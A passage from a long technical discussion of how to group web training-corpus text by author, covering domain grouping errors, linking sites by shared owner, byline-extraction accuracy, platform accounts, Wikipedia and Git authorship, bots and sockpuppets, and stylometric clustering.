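Merge errors are the easiest to find. Newspapers produce many of them, as do forums and blog hosts. CC-News has about 700,000 articles from 8,800 domains, so treating each domain as one author assigns around 80 articles to each on average. The people merged in this way can write quite differently. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi et al., 2025), a study of training methods, used 2,157 articles by 13 *Guardian* writers to train and test a small classifier that identifies the author from a language model's internal representation of the text. Grouping by domain would merge all 13 writers, but the classifier identified the right one for every test article when it used the model's later layers. Topic may have helped, since columnists tend to return to the same subjects.

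Grouping by web address splits one author into several when a person or company owns more than one site. These splits are hard to count because the URLs don't show that, for example, annakowal.example and winterbread.example have the same owner. A blogger who moves to a new address after five years is also counted as two authors, unless deduplication removes the posts that appear at both addresses. The raw archive often contains a redirect from the old address to the new one, which is good evidence of a common owner.

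Copies make the origin of a text uncertain. A news agency's report may appear on hundreds of sites, which puts its writer's text in hundreds of groups unless deduplication leaves a single copy, possibly on the wrong site. Idahl and colleagues compared their German web pages with FineWeb2, a multilingual corpus from Common Crawl, and their results give a rough idea of how often texts appear at more than one address. They found the same URL in FineWeb2 for 6.2 per cent of the pages and a possible near-copy of the text for 11.3 per cent, so at least 5 per cent of the pages had a possible copy there but no matching address.

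That figure overstates the problem of copying between sites. In a sample of the possible copies that were not exact, only 67 per cent passed the usual threshold for near-duplicates. Idahl and colleagues also compared addresses character by character, so a page that moved from http to https on the same site would count as having a different URL. Their corpus avoids some of the uncertainty by storing each exact text once, with every address where the crawler found it. A developer can then look for the most likely original address instead of accepting an arbitrary one.

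Domains also change hands. Anyone can register a domain after its owner lets it lapse, and some buyers want old domains for the links that still point to them. In corpora that combine many years of crawls, such as FineWeb, grouping pages by address can therefore put a local choir's newsletter and a later owner's casino advertisements into one group. The host index could help find such cases, such as when a host disappears for several crawls and comes back in another language. Splitting the group at the gap would usually be right, though it would also split a site that had only gone offline for a year.

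### Linking sites that share an owner

To repair splits, a developer needs evidence from outside the URL. The most direct source is the registration record, which used to give the name, postal address and email address of whoever registered a domain. Since May 2018, when the European Union's data protection law took effect, registrars have withheld most of these details for individuals. Some owners had already used privacy services, each of which put its own name on the records of thousands of unrelated customers. Commercial archives keep older records, but these become less useful as domains expire and new ones replace them.

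Shared tracking codes can also suggest that sites have the same owner. Many owners use one account to measure visits or sell advertising on all their sites, and the account's identifier is visible in the HTML. The older version of Google Analytics used codes such as UA-12345-2, in which the middle number identified the account and the last number identified the site. Google stopped processing data for standard accounts of this kind in July 2023, and the codes that replaced them contain no account number. Publisher numbers for Google's advertising service are still in use, and owners have a reason to keep them correct because they determine who gets paid. They don't help with the many personal sites that carry no advertising.

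The usual way to combine such clues is to treat each domain as a point, draw a line between any two domains that share an identifier, and assume each connected cluster has one owner. A single misleading identifier can merge many unrelated sites. Suppose Anna's blog and her online shop share an advertising number, and the agency that built the shop uses one analytics account for all 300 of its clients' sites. The cluster then contains 301 domains, and Anna's two sites share one author's weight with 299 strangers' sites. Ignoring any identifier that occurs on more than a few dozen domains would prevent the worst of these errors. Requiring two independent clues would prevent more, but would also miss some true links.

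Text extraction removes tracking codes, so they have to come from the original HTML. Live sites are a poor substitute. In August 2026, Idahl and colleagues tried to download a sample of the web pages in their collection and succeeded with 36 per cent, ranging from 75 per cent for pages from the June 2025 crawl to 19 per cent for those from February 2013. When their two sample groups are weighted by size, only about 9 per cent of the pages still had text close to the archived version. So even where an address still works, the current site may provide little evidence of who wrote the old text. Common Crawl's archives are the better source for older pages, and they still contain the Google codes that are no longer in use.

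Linking domains by owner also complicates the computation. Dataset Grouper assigns each document to a group using only that document, so thousands of machines can work at once. Charles and colleagues warn that a method that compares documents with each other may not scale to billions of them. The practical solution is to identify each domain's owner first and store the results in a lookup table that each machine can use independently.

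Even a perfect table of site owners would not show who writes on each site. It would correctly combine one blogger's ten domains, but it would also combine all the newspapers of a publishing group. Grouping by domain already merges the many writers at each newspaper, and combining the newspapers would make that error larger. Common-owner links are therefore best used only for small sites that appear to have one writer each.

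### What training methods already do with URLs

Developers already use URLs in training for other purposes. In metadata conditioning, they put information about each document before its text so that the model can take the source into account. Gao and colleagues added a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" to every document during the first 90 per cent of training, then left it out for the last 10 per cent so that the finished model would not need it. The model did not have to predict the added line. After training on 160 billion tokens, a model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7 on ten standard tests. An ordinary model averaged 55.7 after the same amount of data and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so the method used a third less data. However, Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

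Gao and colleagues then replaced each hostname with a random string, which kept the groups but removed any meaning from the names. The score was again 56.7, so knowing which documents belong together was evidently enough. When they instead replaced the URL with a two- or three-word topic generated by another model, such as "technology leader biography", the score was 56.6. Documents on the same topic come from many writers, so the benefit does not depend on grouping text by author.

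Later work found limits to the method. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on educational web pages, mixing documents with and without URLs throughout training. When each test question came with five worked examples, the model trained with URLs on 60 billion tokens matched an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. This gain almost vanished without the examples. Fan and colleagues could not reproduce the improvement from Gao and colleagues' two-stage recipe, perhaps because they used different data and tests.

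*Beyond URLs* tested the parts of the address separately. The hostname alone raised the average score from 46.7 to 47.2, the path alone raised it to 46.9, and the full URL raised it to 47.7. Detailed scores for each page's educational quality raised the average to 47.3. These scores contain no information about who wrote a page, which again suggests that the models benefit from almost any sufficiently detailed description of a document.

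Metadata conditioning also leaves the group weights unchanged. Every token of the main text still counts once, so a site with a million pages has as much influence on the training loss as before. A developer could combine the two methods by showing the model the hostname and reweighting the groups, but the gains from conditioning would not show whether the weights were fair.

Federated learning comes closer to per-author balancing. In this method, many devices or institutions, called clients, train a shared model without handing over their data. Charles and colleagues simulated this by treating each web domain in C4 as a client, and trained models of up to about a billion parameters. They use "federated" loosely, for any data divided into groups, wherever it is stored.

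The mathematics can be identical to equal group weighting. Liu (2026), in *FedLore*, a paper on making federated training cheaper, states the goal as minimising

f(W) = (1/N) · Σ_i f_i(W)

where W here stands for the model's parameters, N is the number of clients and f_i is the average loss on client i's data. Each client counts equally, however much text it has. If the clients are personal phones, this comes close to giving each person an equal say, because most phones have one user. If they are web domains, the same formula gives one share to Anna's blog and one to the whole of nytimes.com. Charles and colleagues chose domains because they produce a large collection of realistically uneven groups, and their experiments did not test how many people had written each one.

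## Reading names and account identifiers

A newspaper's writers all share its web address, but bylines can distinguish them. Usernames can do the same on a forum. Developers usually have to extract both from the raw HTML. Names also introduce errors, since two people may share a name and one person may use several.

### Where a page keeps its author's name

Anna Kowal's post about winter bread could carry her name in several places. Readers see the byline "By Anna Kowal". The head of the HTML, which browsers do not display, may include an author tag. Many blogging programs also add structured data, a machine-readable description that labels the page as a blog post and identifies its author as a person named Anna Kowal. The byline may also link to a list of all her posts, and the surrounding markup may include a label such as "author" or "byline".

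Most structured data uses the vocabulary of Schema.org, a project that several search engine companies set up in 2011. Its *author* property applies to ratings as well as content, so the author fields on a shop's product page may name customers who left reviews. A program has to check what each field describes before it credits anyone with writing the page.

*Author Unknown* (Hatwar, Partridge and colleagues, 2024) tested five software packages that look for these clues. Newspaper3k searches for tags and labels such as "author", "byline" and "dc.creator". News-please partly relies on Newspaper3k, so the two give nearly identical results. Trafilatura tries a series of rules, with fallbacks for many kinds of publishing software. Go-readability strips out buttons, scripts and advertisements to find the main text and metadata, and ExtractNet uses a machine-learning model.

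The researchers also built a simple baseline that ignores the markup. It finds the names in each article's text and picks the three that occur least often, because an article rarely repeats its author's name.

### How often extractors find the right name

The test used 754 news articles from early 2023 in ten languages. Annotators marked the words that credited each article to someone and found 715 authors. The table shows each tool's average ROUGE-L score, which is based on the longest sequence of characters that the extracted name shares with the right one. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and a dash means the tool never produced matching characters.

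| Language (articles) | Trafilatura | Go-readability | ExtractNet | news-please | Newspaper3k | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish (30) | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Greek (32) | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.08 | – |
| German (99) | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| English (94) | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Danish (30) | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
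| Chinese (75) | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.11 | – |
| Russian (94) | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.13 | – |
| French (100) | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.15 | – |
| Urdu (100) | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.22 | – |
| Hindi (100) | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.05 | – |

Trafilatura and Go-readability did best overall, but neither is reliable in every language. The scores measure overlap in characters, so Trafilatura's score of 0.48 for English does not mean that it found 48 per cent of the authors.

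Hatwar and colleagues included articles with no stated author to catch false positives, but did not report how often each tool returned a name for them. Their other measure, normalised edit distance, allows a rough estimate. It counts the changes needed to turn the extracted name into the right one, relative to the length of the names, so 0 is perfect. A tool that always returned nothing would score 0 on every article without an author and 1 on all the others. The baseline apparently did this in Hindi, where it averaged exactly 0.37 over 100 articles, which implies that 63 had no author. Go-readability averaged 0.89, so if no article can score above 1, it must have returned a name for at least 52 of those 63. By the same reasoning, Trafilatura did so for at least 28.

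Articles without an author also lower the ROUGE-L averages, because they score zero even when a tool correctly returns no name. The highest possible Hindi score was therefore about 0.37. Trafilatura's 0.15 is 0.41 of that limit, close to the 0.39 that the same adjustment gives for the best Russian score. In French, a tool that always returned nothing would have an edit distance of about 0.62, and the best packages reached only 0.56.

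For per-author balancing, a false name does more harm than a missing one. When a name is missing, coverage drops, but the developer can fall back on the web address. A false name puts the text in another author's group, and an extractor that repeatedly mistakes a phrase such as "Share this article" for a name merges many writers into one group. A developer should therefore prefer an extractor that returns nothing when the evidence is weak.

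Such results go out of date as websites and software change. Media Cloud, the news-research project where three of the four researchers work, withdrew an earlier test because it used old, unmaintained versions of two extractors.

A newer approach, *PACE* (Liu and Srikanth, 2026), learns the layout of each site. A language model reads about five pages from a site and records where the title, author and other fields are. An ordinary program then uses these instructions to process the rest of the site. Across 21 sites, 16 of them news publishers, PACE scored 0.755 for metadata accuracy and Trafilatura scored 0.574. These scores cover up to eleven fields, including titles and dates, and Liu and Srikanth gave no separate score for authors. The reference answers came from GPT-5.4, which had also learned the layouts, and this may have favoured PACE. Learning the layout of every site would take a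 lot of computation, but a developer could start with the few hosts that supply much of the text.

### How many sites and pages name an author

PPC Land's *Google and Schema.org finally show how the web uses structured data* (2026) reports that Schema.org's author property appears on more than 10 million domains in Google's index. Only 31 of 4,587 properties reach that level. A domain counts if it uses the property even once, according to Schema.org's *About Usage Statistics*. The published figures are ranges with no total number of domains, so they do not show what share of sites name an author.

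Brinkmann (2025) reported that 44 per cent of the 37.4 million domains and 51 per cent of the 2.4 billion pages in the October 2024 Common Crawl had structured data of some kind. The share with an author field must be well below these figures, because much of the structured data describes menus, products and businesses.

Page types that normally have an author are rare in general surveys. The Web Almanac's *Structured data* (2024) found JSON-LD, the most common format for Schema.org labels, on 41 per cent of pages. But only 1.4 per cent of pages used it to label a blog post, and 0.18 per cent used it to label an article. The survey draws heavily on home pages, which seldom have a single author, so both of these shares would presumably be higher in a training corpus.

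News pages name authors much more often. In *Infini-News*, Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev (2026) ran Trafilatura over Common Crawl's entire news archive, 1.357 billion articles from August 2016 to April 2026, and got an author's name from 75.1 per cent of them. They did not report checking the names against the pages, and the test by Hatwar and colleagues suggests that many are wrong. The archive also includes non-news pages. *Comparison of Common Crawl News & GDELT* (2026) found more than 92,000 pages from nike.com and nearly 20,000 from Reddit among 104 million in six months of data, which is too few to change the 75.1 per cent figure much.

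Most of these names probably come from structured data or visible bylines. The GDELT Project's *Compiling a Histogram of Meta Tags from the Global Embedded Metadata Graph* counted the tags in the HTML head of news pages from about half a day, and no author tag was among the 20 most common. The twentieth was on 29.8 per cent of pages, so any author tag was on fewer.

### Why a name is not yet an author

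Lazzaroni and colleagues found 14.9 million different author strings in about a billion articles. That is roughly 68 articles per string, compared with over 13,000 per registered domain in the archive. Bylines therefore divide news text far more finely than domains do, but many strings do not correspond to exactly one person.

One writer's name can appear in several forms. "Anna Kowal", "ANNA KOWAL", "By Anna Kowal, Food Editor" and "A. Kowal" would count as four authors unless the developer standardizes them. A program can easily ignore capitalization, delete "By" and common job titles, and split a joint byline at the word "and". Matching names is harder when a writer changes their surname, or when newspapers spell a Russian name differently in the Latin alphabet.

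Some names are shared by many writers. For years "admin" was the default username in WordPress, the most widely used blogging software, so grouping by name alone would merge the owners of many unrelated blogs. Developers can avoid this by pairing each name with its site. "Admin" then works as a label for the author of a one-person blog, but "Staff" on a newspaper's site may cover the whole newsroom, so the developer should treat it as an organisation.

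Structured data can help here because it distinguishes people from organisations. In a 2024 analysis, Search Engine Journal counted 925,000 cases where an article was linked to a person as its author, and 217,000 where a blog post was. The label's accuracy depends on the site's software, which may describe "admin" as a person.

Metadata doesn't reveal ghostwriters. If the aim is to balance opinions, it still seems right to credit a politician with a column that an aide drafted, because the politician chose to publish those views. A ghostwriter with ten clients would then count as ten authors, which is a problem only if the aim is to balance writing styles.

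### Telling apart people who share a name

Within one site, identical full names usually belong to the same person. Across sites, a developer needs name disambiguation. A typical system first sorts texts into blocks by the author's surname and first initial, to avoid comparing every text with every other. It then estimates the probability that the same person wrote both texts in each pair within a block, and combines the likely pairs into groups.

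The middle step often uses Bayes' rule. With pieces of evidence e_1, e_2 and so on,

odds(same author | evidence) = odds(same author) × Π_k P(e_k | same author) / P(e_k | different authors)

Suppose two posts on different sites carry the name Anna Kowal, and one in ten such pairs has the same author. The starting odds are 1 to 9. Both posts are about baking, which is true of, say, 50 per cent of pairs with the same author and 5 per cent of other pairs. That multiplies the odds by 10 to give a probability of 53 per cent, so a shared topic is not enough. If both pages also link to the same social media profile, and such a shared link is 300 times as common among pairs with the same author, the probability rises above 99 per cent. The calculation assumes the two clues are independent, which is rarely quite true.

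Two texts that share a rare name are more likely to have the same author than two that share a common one, so matches on very common names need much stronger evidence. When matches are combined into groups, one false match can merge whole groups. The same can happen when a developer links sites by shared identifiers. Better systems look for pairs within a group that clearly have different authors, and remove the weakest link between them.

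Disambiguation can work well in scholarly databases, where conditions are good. In 2009, Vetle Torvik and Neil Smalheiser worked out who wrote 15.3 million articles in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research. They estimated a recall of about 98.8 per cent. About 0.5 per cent of the groups wrongly combined different people, and about 2 per cent of the articles were wrongly separated from others by the same person. Scientific papers list co-authors and employers, and sometimes email addresses. Most web pages provide less information, although an "about" page may fill some of the gaps, so error rates are likely to be higher.

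Some writers declare which profiles are theirs. Schema.org's "sameAs" property lists other pages about the same person or organisation, and the Web Almanac found links of this kind to LinkedIn on 1.11 per cent of pages and to Facebook on 4.53 per cent. Many of these pages belong to businesses. The social network Mastodon uses a stronger version, in which a profile and a personal website must link to each other. This is good evidence of a common owner because a stranger can't create both links.

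### How unevenly accounts contribute

Platforms such as Reddit and Stack Exchange give every account a unique name or number, so they avoid the problem of shared names. The datasets that Charles and colleagues compared show how much text each account contributes.

| Collection | Accounts | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | 90th ÷ 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 1.7 million | 58 words | 257 words | 1,720 words | 30 |
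| Stack Overflow | 0.3 million | 1,200 words | 2,700 words | 11,000 words | 9 |
| Amazon reviews | 1.5 million | 278 words | 1,100 words | 5,000 words | 18 |
| Blog corpus | 17,000 | 551 words | 2,000 words | 13,000 words | 24 |

For the web domains in C4, the ratio in the last column is 134, so accounts in these collections are much more equal in size than domains. The mean Reddit account has about 700 words, less than three times the median, while the mean C4 domain is ten times the median. However, these collections are selections prepared for experiments and probably leave out many people who posted only once or twice, so the full platforms must be more uneven.

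### Reddit and Stack Exchange

A Reddit account posts under the same username in all of the site's communities. People may keep several accounts, and some open one just to ask a single embarrassing question. If someone deletes an account, its posts stay online but their author is shown as "deleted". A program that mistook this label for a username would merge a huge number of strangers into one author. An archive that copied the posts before the deletion may still have the original names.

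Reddit data has become harder to get. The archive Pushshift used to give researchers almost all public Reddit posts, including 5.6 billion comments from 2005 to 2019. In 2023 Reddit restricted Pushshift's access and began charging for heavy use of the Reddit API. Pushshift later reopened, but only to Reddit's moderators. In 2024 Reddit barred crawlers that don't have a licence. Common Crawl complies with this rule, so its recent crawls should contain few new Reddit pages. Volunteers have continued to compile and share copies without Reddit's approval. For a developer in 2026, the main options are an old archive, an unofficial copy, or an agreement with Reddit.

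Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow. Its data dump gives the account number behind each question, answer and comment, and a separate number that links one person's accounts across the network, so they don't have to be matched by other means. The dump also records edits. Other users often correct a post, and crediting the whole text to the original poster then overstates that person's share.

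Since July 2024, users have had to log in to download the dump and agree not to train large language models on it. Older copies without this condition still circulate as of 2026. A developer who wants to use the data to balance a training corpus has to consider whether the terms permit this use.

### Who wrote each word of Wikipedia

Wikipedia articles have many authors, but the site keeps every version of each article along with the name of the editor who saved it. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, publishes these histories for anyone to download. A program can compare successive versions and credit each word to the editor who first added it.

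Suppose Anna starts an article with the sentence "Rye bread needs a warm kitchen", and Ben adds "in winter". A vandal then deletes everything, and Carla restores it. A program that compares each version only with the previous one would credit Carla with all eight words. A program that also checks earlier versions would credit Anna with six and Ben with two, because those words existed before the vandalism.

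In 2014, Fabian Flöck and Maribel Acosta published an algorithm of this kind called WikiWho. It was right on average for 95 per cent of 240 words whose origin people had checked by hand. Three years later, Flöck and other researchers showed that word-level authorship is practical for an entire encyclopedia by releasing a dataset of all 13.5 billion words and other tokens ever added to the English articles that still existed in October 2016.

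The result still needs some interpretation, because an editor who pastes in a paragraph from an old, out-of-copyright encyclopedia gets credit for writing it. An editor who rewords a sentence gets credit for the new words, even though someone else supplied the facts and structure. When the goal is to balance opinions, it is doubtful whether Wikipedia's authors should count as individuals at all, since the site's rules require editors to keep their own views out of the articles.

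Sorin Matei and Brian Britt found that about 1 per cent of editors produced 77 per cent of the content in Wikipedia's first ten years. With contributions this uneven, strict per-author balancing would give enormous weight to the words of someone who added only five, so a developer who uses word-level authorship will need to limit how much extra weight any text can get.

Edits made without an account are also hard to attribute. Wikipedia used to label them by IP address, but a whole school might share one address, and a person's address could change from day to day. Wikimedia has been replacing these addresses with temporary accounts that a browser keeps for up to 90 days. This makes it less likely that several people will be counted as one author, but someone who edits for years without registering will be split into many.

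### Who wrote each line of code

As of 2026, code is one of the easiest kinds of text to group by author. Most software projects use Git, a program that stores every change as a "commit" with its author's name and email address. Git can trace each line of a file to the commit that last changed it. Anyone can copy the full history of a public project, and Software Heritage, a non-profit archive, preserves many histories even after the original project disappears.

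Programmers type their own name and email address into Git's settings, and Git does not check them, so someone who uses a work laptop and a home computer may have two identities. In 2020, Tanner Fry and colleagues took 38 million identities from about two billion commits and used a trained model to match those belonging to the same person. They found that 14.8 million identities belonged to 5.4 million people. If each remaining identity belongs to a different person, the data contains about 28.6 million programmers, and counting identities overstates their number by about a third.

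A few programmers usually write most of a project's code. In 2002, Audris Mockus and colleagues reported that 15 of the nearly 400 people who had contributed to the Apache web server wrote 88 per cent of the added lines. Commits can credit the wrong person. Someone who copies a library into a project is recorded as the author of every line in it, and someone who reformats a file is recorded as the latest author of lines that others wrote. When a programmer uses an AI coding tool, the commit usually carries the programmer's name, though some tools add themselves as a co-author.

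### Bots, shared accounts and people with several accounts

Some accounts have no human author. Wikipedia requires most bots to register and labels their edits, so a developer can remove them. This makes a large difference in some languages. A bot called Lsjbot wrote most of the articles in the Cebuano edition, one of the largest by number of articles. In 2020, Tapajit Dey and colleagues identified 461 bots that each had more than 1,000 code commits and had made 13.8 million in total.

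Bots that pose as people are harder to count. In 2017, Onur Varol and colleagues estimated that between 9 and 15 per cent of active English-language Twitter accounts were bots. They classified accounts by behaviour, so they could have mistaken an unusually active person for a bot. Language models have since made it easier to imitate people. In 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich disclosed that they had posted more than a thousand AI-written comments on a Reddit debating forum without telling its members.

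Sockpuppets are extra accounts through which one person pretends to be several. Srijan Kumar and colleagues searched for them in 2017 on nine discussion sites with about 2.9 million accounts. They looked for accounts that had, at least three times, posted in the same discussion from the same IP address within 15 minutes of each other. With this rule they found 3,656 sockpuppets run by 1,623 people. At that rate, extra accounts would add less than 0.1 per cent to the number of authors. The true figure is certainly higher, because the rule misses anyone who uses their accounts in different discussions or on different days.

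Ordinary sockpuppets probably do little damage to per-author balancing. Organised groups could do more, because under equal weighting each account they add increases the group's total weight. In 2015, for example, Wikipedia's editors blocked 381 accounts that they linked to a single paid-editing operation. Outsiders rarely have the IP addresses used to find such groups, so they would have to rely on timing, repeated text or writing style.

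Shared accounts are even harder to measure. Only the platform can see how many devices log in to an account, and that count does not show how many people use the devices. Company accounts are the most likely to have several writers, so a developer can treat them as organisations.

### Matching a crawled thread to its posters

It is hard to tell who wrote what in a crawled thread once text extraction has removed the usernames. For independent forums, the best source of usernames is the raw HTML, because few of these forums publish a dump of their data.

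For large platforms, a data dump can supply the missing names. The URL of a Reddit thread contains the thread's identifier, and the dump lists every comment under that identifier with its author. Stack Exchange URLs contain a question number that works the same way. A program can find the thread in the dump from the URL alone, then search the crawled text for each comment.

This second step often fails for short posts. In the Reddit data that Charles and colleagues describe, the median example has 21 words and a tenth have seven or fewer, so two people in a thread may well have written the same thing. People also edit or delete comments between the crawl and the dump. Reddit shows only some of the comments in a long thread until a reader asks for more, so the crawled page may lack many that are in the dump. The program can still match the comments on the page, but counting only those comments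 underestimates how much each person wrote.

If the developer is building a new corpus and is allowed to use the dump, it is simpler to train on the dump and leave out the crawled pages from that platform. The dump already divides the text by account, and leaving out the crawled pages avoids counting the same comments twice. Matching makes more sense when the corpus is already fixed, for example when a researcher wants to measure how unevenly different people contributed to an existing model's training data. Matching also connects that text to people's full posting histories, which makes the account holders easier to identify.

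## Grouping texts by writing style

When a page has lost its byline and its site has many writers, neither the web address nor an account name can tell the writers apart. Writing style still might, because it can be analyzed using only the text already in the corpus. Researchers have used style as evidence of authorship for decades, but most of their results come from easier problems than inferring authorship in an unlabeled corpus.

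### Four tasks

| Task | What the researcher has | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | A text, and writing samples from a list of candidates | Which candidate wrote it? |
| Verification | Two texts | Did the same person write both? |
| Retrieval | A text and a large pool of others | Which texts in the pool most probably share its author? |
| Clustering | A collection of texts without names | Which texts belong together, and how many authors are there? |

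Balancing an unlabeled corpus is a clustering problem. Attribution needs writing samples from every candidate, which the corpus lacks. Verification and retrieval work without names, but they only score pairs of texts, so the developer still has to turn those scores into groups. In most attribution and retrieval tests, the right answer is always among the candidates. On the web, many texts are the only one their author contributed, and a good system has to leave those texts ungrouped.

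Clustering tests have mostly been small. *Authorship clustering using multi-headed recurrent neural networks* (2016) describes the task in that year's PAN text forensics competition. Entrants received sets of up to 100 documents and had to group each set by author without knowing the number of authors. Each document had one author, and all the documents in a set shared a language and a genre. A web corpus can have billions of documents, which may differ in language and genre and may have more than one author each.

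*STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) is a benchmark for measures of style. Its clustering test is made easier by giving each model the true number of groups, but the best score in the main comparison was only 26 out of 100. A model scores well if each of its clusters contains one kind of text and each kind stays in one cluster. Some of the datasets group texts by formality or by the AI model that wrote them, so the score does not measure authorship alone. The model that did best at finding other texts by the same author scored 78 on that task and 20 on clustering. The two scales differ, but a model can evidently rank likely matches well and still form poor groups.

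### From habits to numbers

Stylometry relies on small choices that writers make repeatedly. In *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives the example of "since" and "because", which are nearly interchangeable but used in different proportions by different people. One such marker typically provides less than one bit of information about the author, and one bit is only enough to halve the number of candidates. Identifying one person among a million takes about 20 bits, so a system has to combine many markers.

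Function words, such as "the", "of" and "but", are among the oldest markers of style. *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift* (Wang, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an experiment with eight Dutch students who wrote on the same set topics. Comparing the frequencies of 60 function words correctly identified which of two students had written a text in 81.5 per cent of cases. With 50 function words and eight punctuation marks, accuracy rose to 88.1 per cent.

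Another common choice is the character trigram, a run of three characters such as "ing". Trigrams capture spelling, word endings and punctuation, and a program can count them in any language without a dictionary. Researchers also measure sentence length, grammatical structure, habitual misspellings and preferences among synonyms. A program represents each text as a list of numbers for these features and compares the lists.

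Newer systems learn what to measure by training a neural network to convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts by the same author have similar embeddings. The training examples usually come from platforms with usernames, so any errors in the account labels affect the embeddings. If two people share an account, for example, the network learns to treat their styles as one.

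Agarwal, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank*, describe a typical training procedure:

1. Choose a batch of N authors and take two texts by each.
2. Compute an embedding for each of the 2N texts.
3. For each text q, compute its similarity s to the other text by the same author, q⁺, and to the 2N − 2 texts by other people.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the loss

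ℓ_q = −log [ exp(s(q, q⁺)/τ) / Σ_c exp(s(q, c)/τ) ]

The sum covers q⁺ and all the texts by other people. The constant τ controls how much a small difference in similarity affects the loss. Suppose τ is 0.1, the similarity between Anna Kowal's two posts is 0.8, and the batch contains only one text by another person. If that text's similarity to Anna's first post is 0.6, the fraction in brackets is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If its similarity is also 0.8, the fraction falls to 0.5 and the loss rises to 0.69.

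The network therefore learns most from different authors who seem to write alike, so Agarwal and colleagues fill each batch with similar texts by different people. They also choose the two texts by each author that differ most in content, and drop the author if even those are too similar. This makes it harder for the network to succeed by matching topics. Their training set had 197,559 authors, with two documents of at least 350 words from each.

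Such training seems to capture more than topic. Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2023), in *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?*, hid all nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the training texts, nearly half of the words. The resulting embeddings were usually only slightly worse at finding texts by the same author. The researchers concluded that the embeddings depend substantially on style but still contain some information about topic.

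### From similarities to clusters

The last step is to group the texts by similarity, using methods that are well established in author name disambiguation. *Ethnicity sensitive author disambiguation using semi-supervised learning* (2015) describes a bottom-up procedure in which every record starts as its own group and the program repeatedly merges the two most similar groups until the remaining ones are too far apart.

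The grouping depends on how the program measures the distance between groups. Single linkage uses their closest pair of texts, so one misleading pair is enough to merge them. Complete linkage uses the most distant pair, which prevents many false merges but splits up the texts of people whose writing varies. Average linkage is a compromise that uses the mean distance over all pairs.

*Practical Author Name Disambiguation under Metadata Constraints* (2025) instead uses DBSCAN, which groups records in dense regions. The developer chooses a radius and a minimum number of records, and a group can grow only around a record that has enough neighbours within the radius. DBSCAN does not need the number of authors in advance, and it leaves isolated records ungrouped. A high minimum would be a poor choice for balancing, because it would leave out people who write little, and they are the people balancing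 should help. If the minimum is five, for example, the texts of someone who wrote only two can never form a group on their own.

### The 2012 study of 100,000 blogs

Until 2012, few studies had tried to distinguish more than a few hundred authors. Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012), in *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, tried it with 100,000. They described each post with about 1,200 features and tried to exclude topic, for example by counting only function words. They then removed three posts from a blog, treated them as anonymous, and had a program guess which blog they came from.

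The program's first guess was right about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 0.001 per cent for a random guess. The right blog was among its top 20 guesses in about 35 per cent of cases. The researchers then let the program give no answer when its confidence was low. This raised precision from 20 to over 80 per cent but halved recall, so the program correctly identified about 10 per cent of the authors.

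A second experiment is closer to what a corpus developer needs. The researchers found about 2,000 pairs of blogs by the same person, using Google profiles that listed more than one site. The program received one blog and searched for its partner among the 99,999 others. Its first guess was right about 12 per cent of the time. Letting it decline to answer raised precision to just over 50 per cent but halved recall, so it correctly linked about 6 per cent of the pairs and made almost as many wrong links. Matching by style would therefore rejoin few of the same-author blogs that grouping by web address separates. In a real corpus, most blogs have no partner, and each of these could also be falsely linked.

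### Results from 2025 and 2026

Agarwal and colleagues built one of the strongest recent retrieval systems. An embedding model searches the whole pool, then a slower model processes the query together with each of the best candidates and reranks them. The test texts come from HIATUS, a US government research programme, and the query always differs from its match in both genre and topic. In one case, the same person wrote instructions for making a curtain tie-back and a news report about an earthquake.

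The pool contained tens of thousands of authors. The new system had a correct match in its top eight results more often than the previous best system, by 22.3 percentage points for texts with a median length of 581 words and by 34.4 points for texts with a median of 206 words. These are large improvements, though every query had at least one correct match in the pool.

Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2026) tested a greater variety of text in *AuthBench*, with 21,002 queries and a pool of 21,808 documents in ten languages. They compared 47 neural models without training any on the task, and the best had a text by the right author among its top five results for 25.8 per cent of queries. A simple comparison of character sequences reached 19.7 per cent. The best score was 83.8 per cent for research papers, but only 23.2 per cent for blogs and 11.9 per cent for product reviews. Training the models on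 authorship would presumably raise their scores.

Zeng, Alipoormolabashi and colleagues tested how well LUAR, a widely used author embedding, verifies authorship in *Residualized Similarity for Faithfully Explainable Authorship Verification* (2025). It scored 0.84 on Reddit comments of more than 20 words and 0.91 on Amazon reviews. The score is the probability that LUAR rates a random pair of texts by one author as more similar than a random pair by two authors, so guessing would give 0.5. Half of the test pairs had the same author, a far higher proportion than in any web corpus.

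General-purpose language models are an alternative to embeddings, but they need much more computation. In a small retrieval test by Rivera Soto and colleagues, LUAR ranked the right author first for 83 per cent of queries. GPT-5.2 did so for 59 per cent and used more than 750 times as much computation. The strongest models of late 2026 can often name a prolific writer from a single text, but *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate under 2 per cent for writers that the model labels as unfamiliar.

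### When the topic or genre changes

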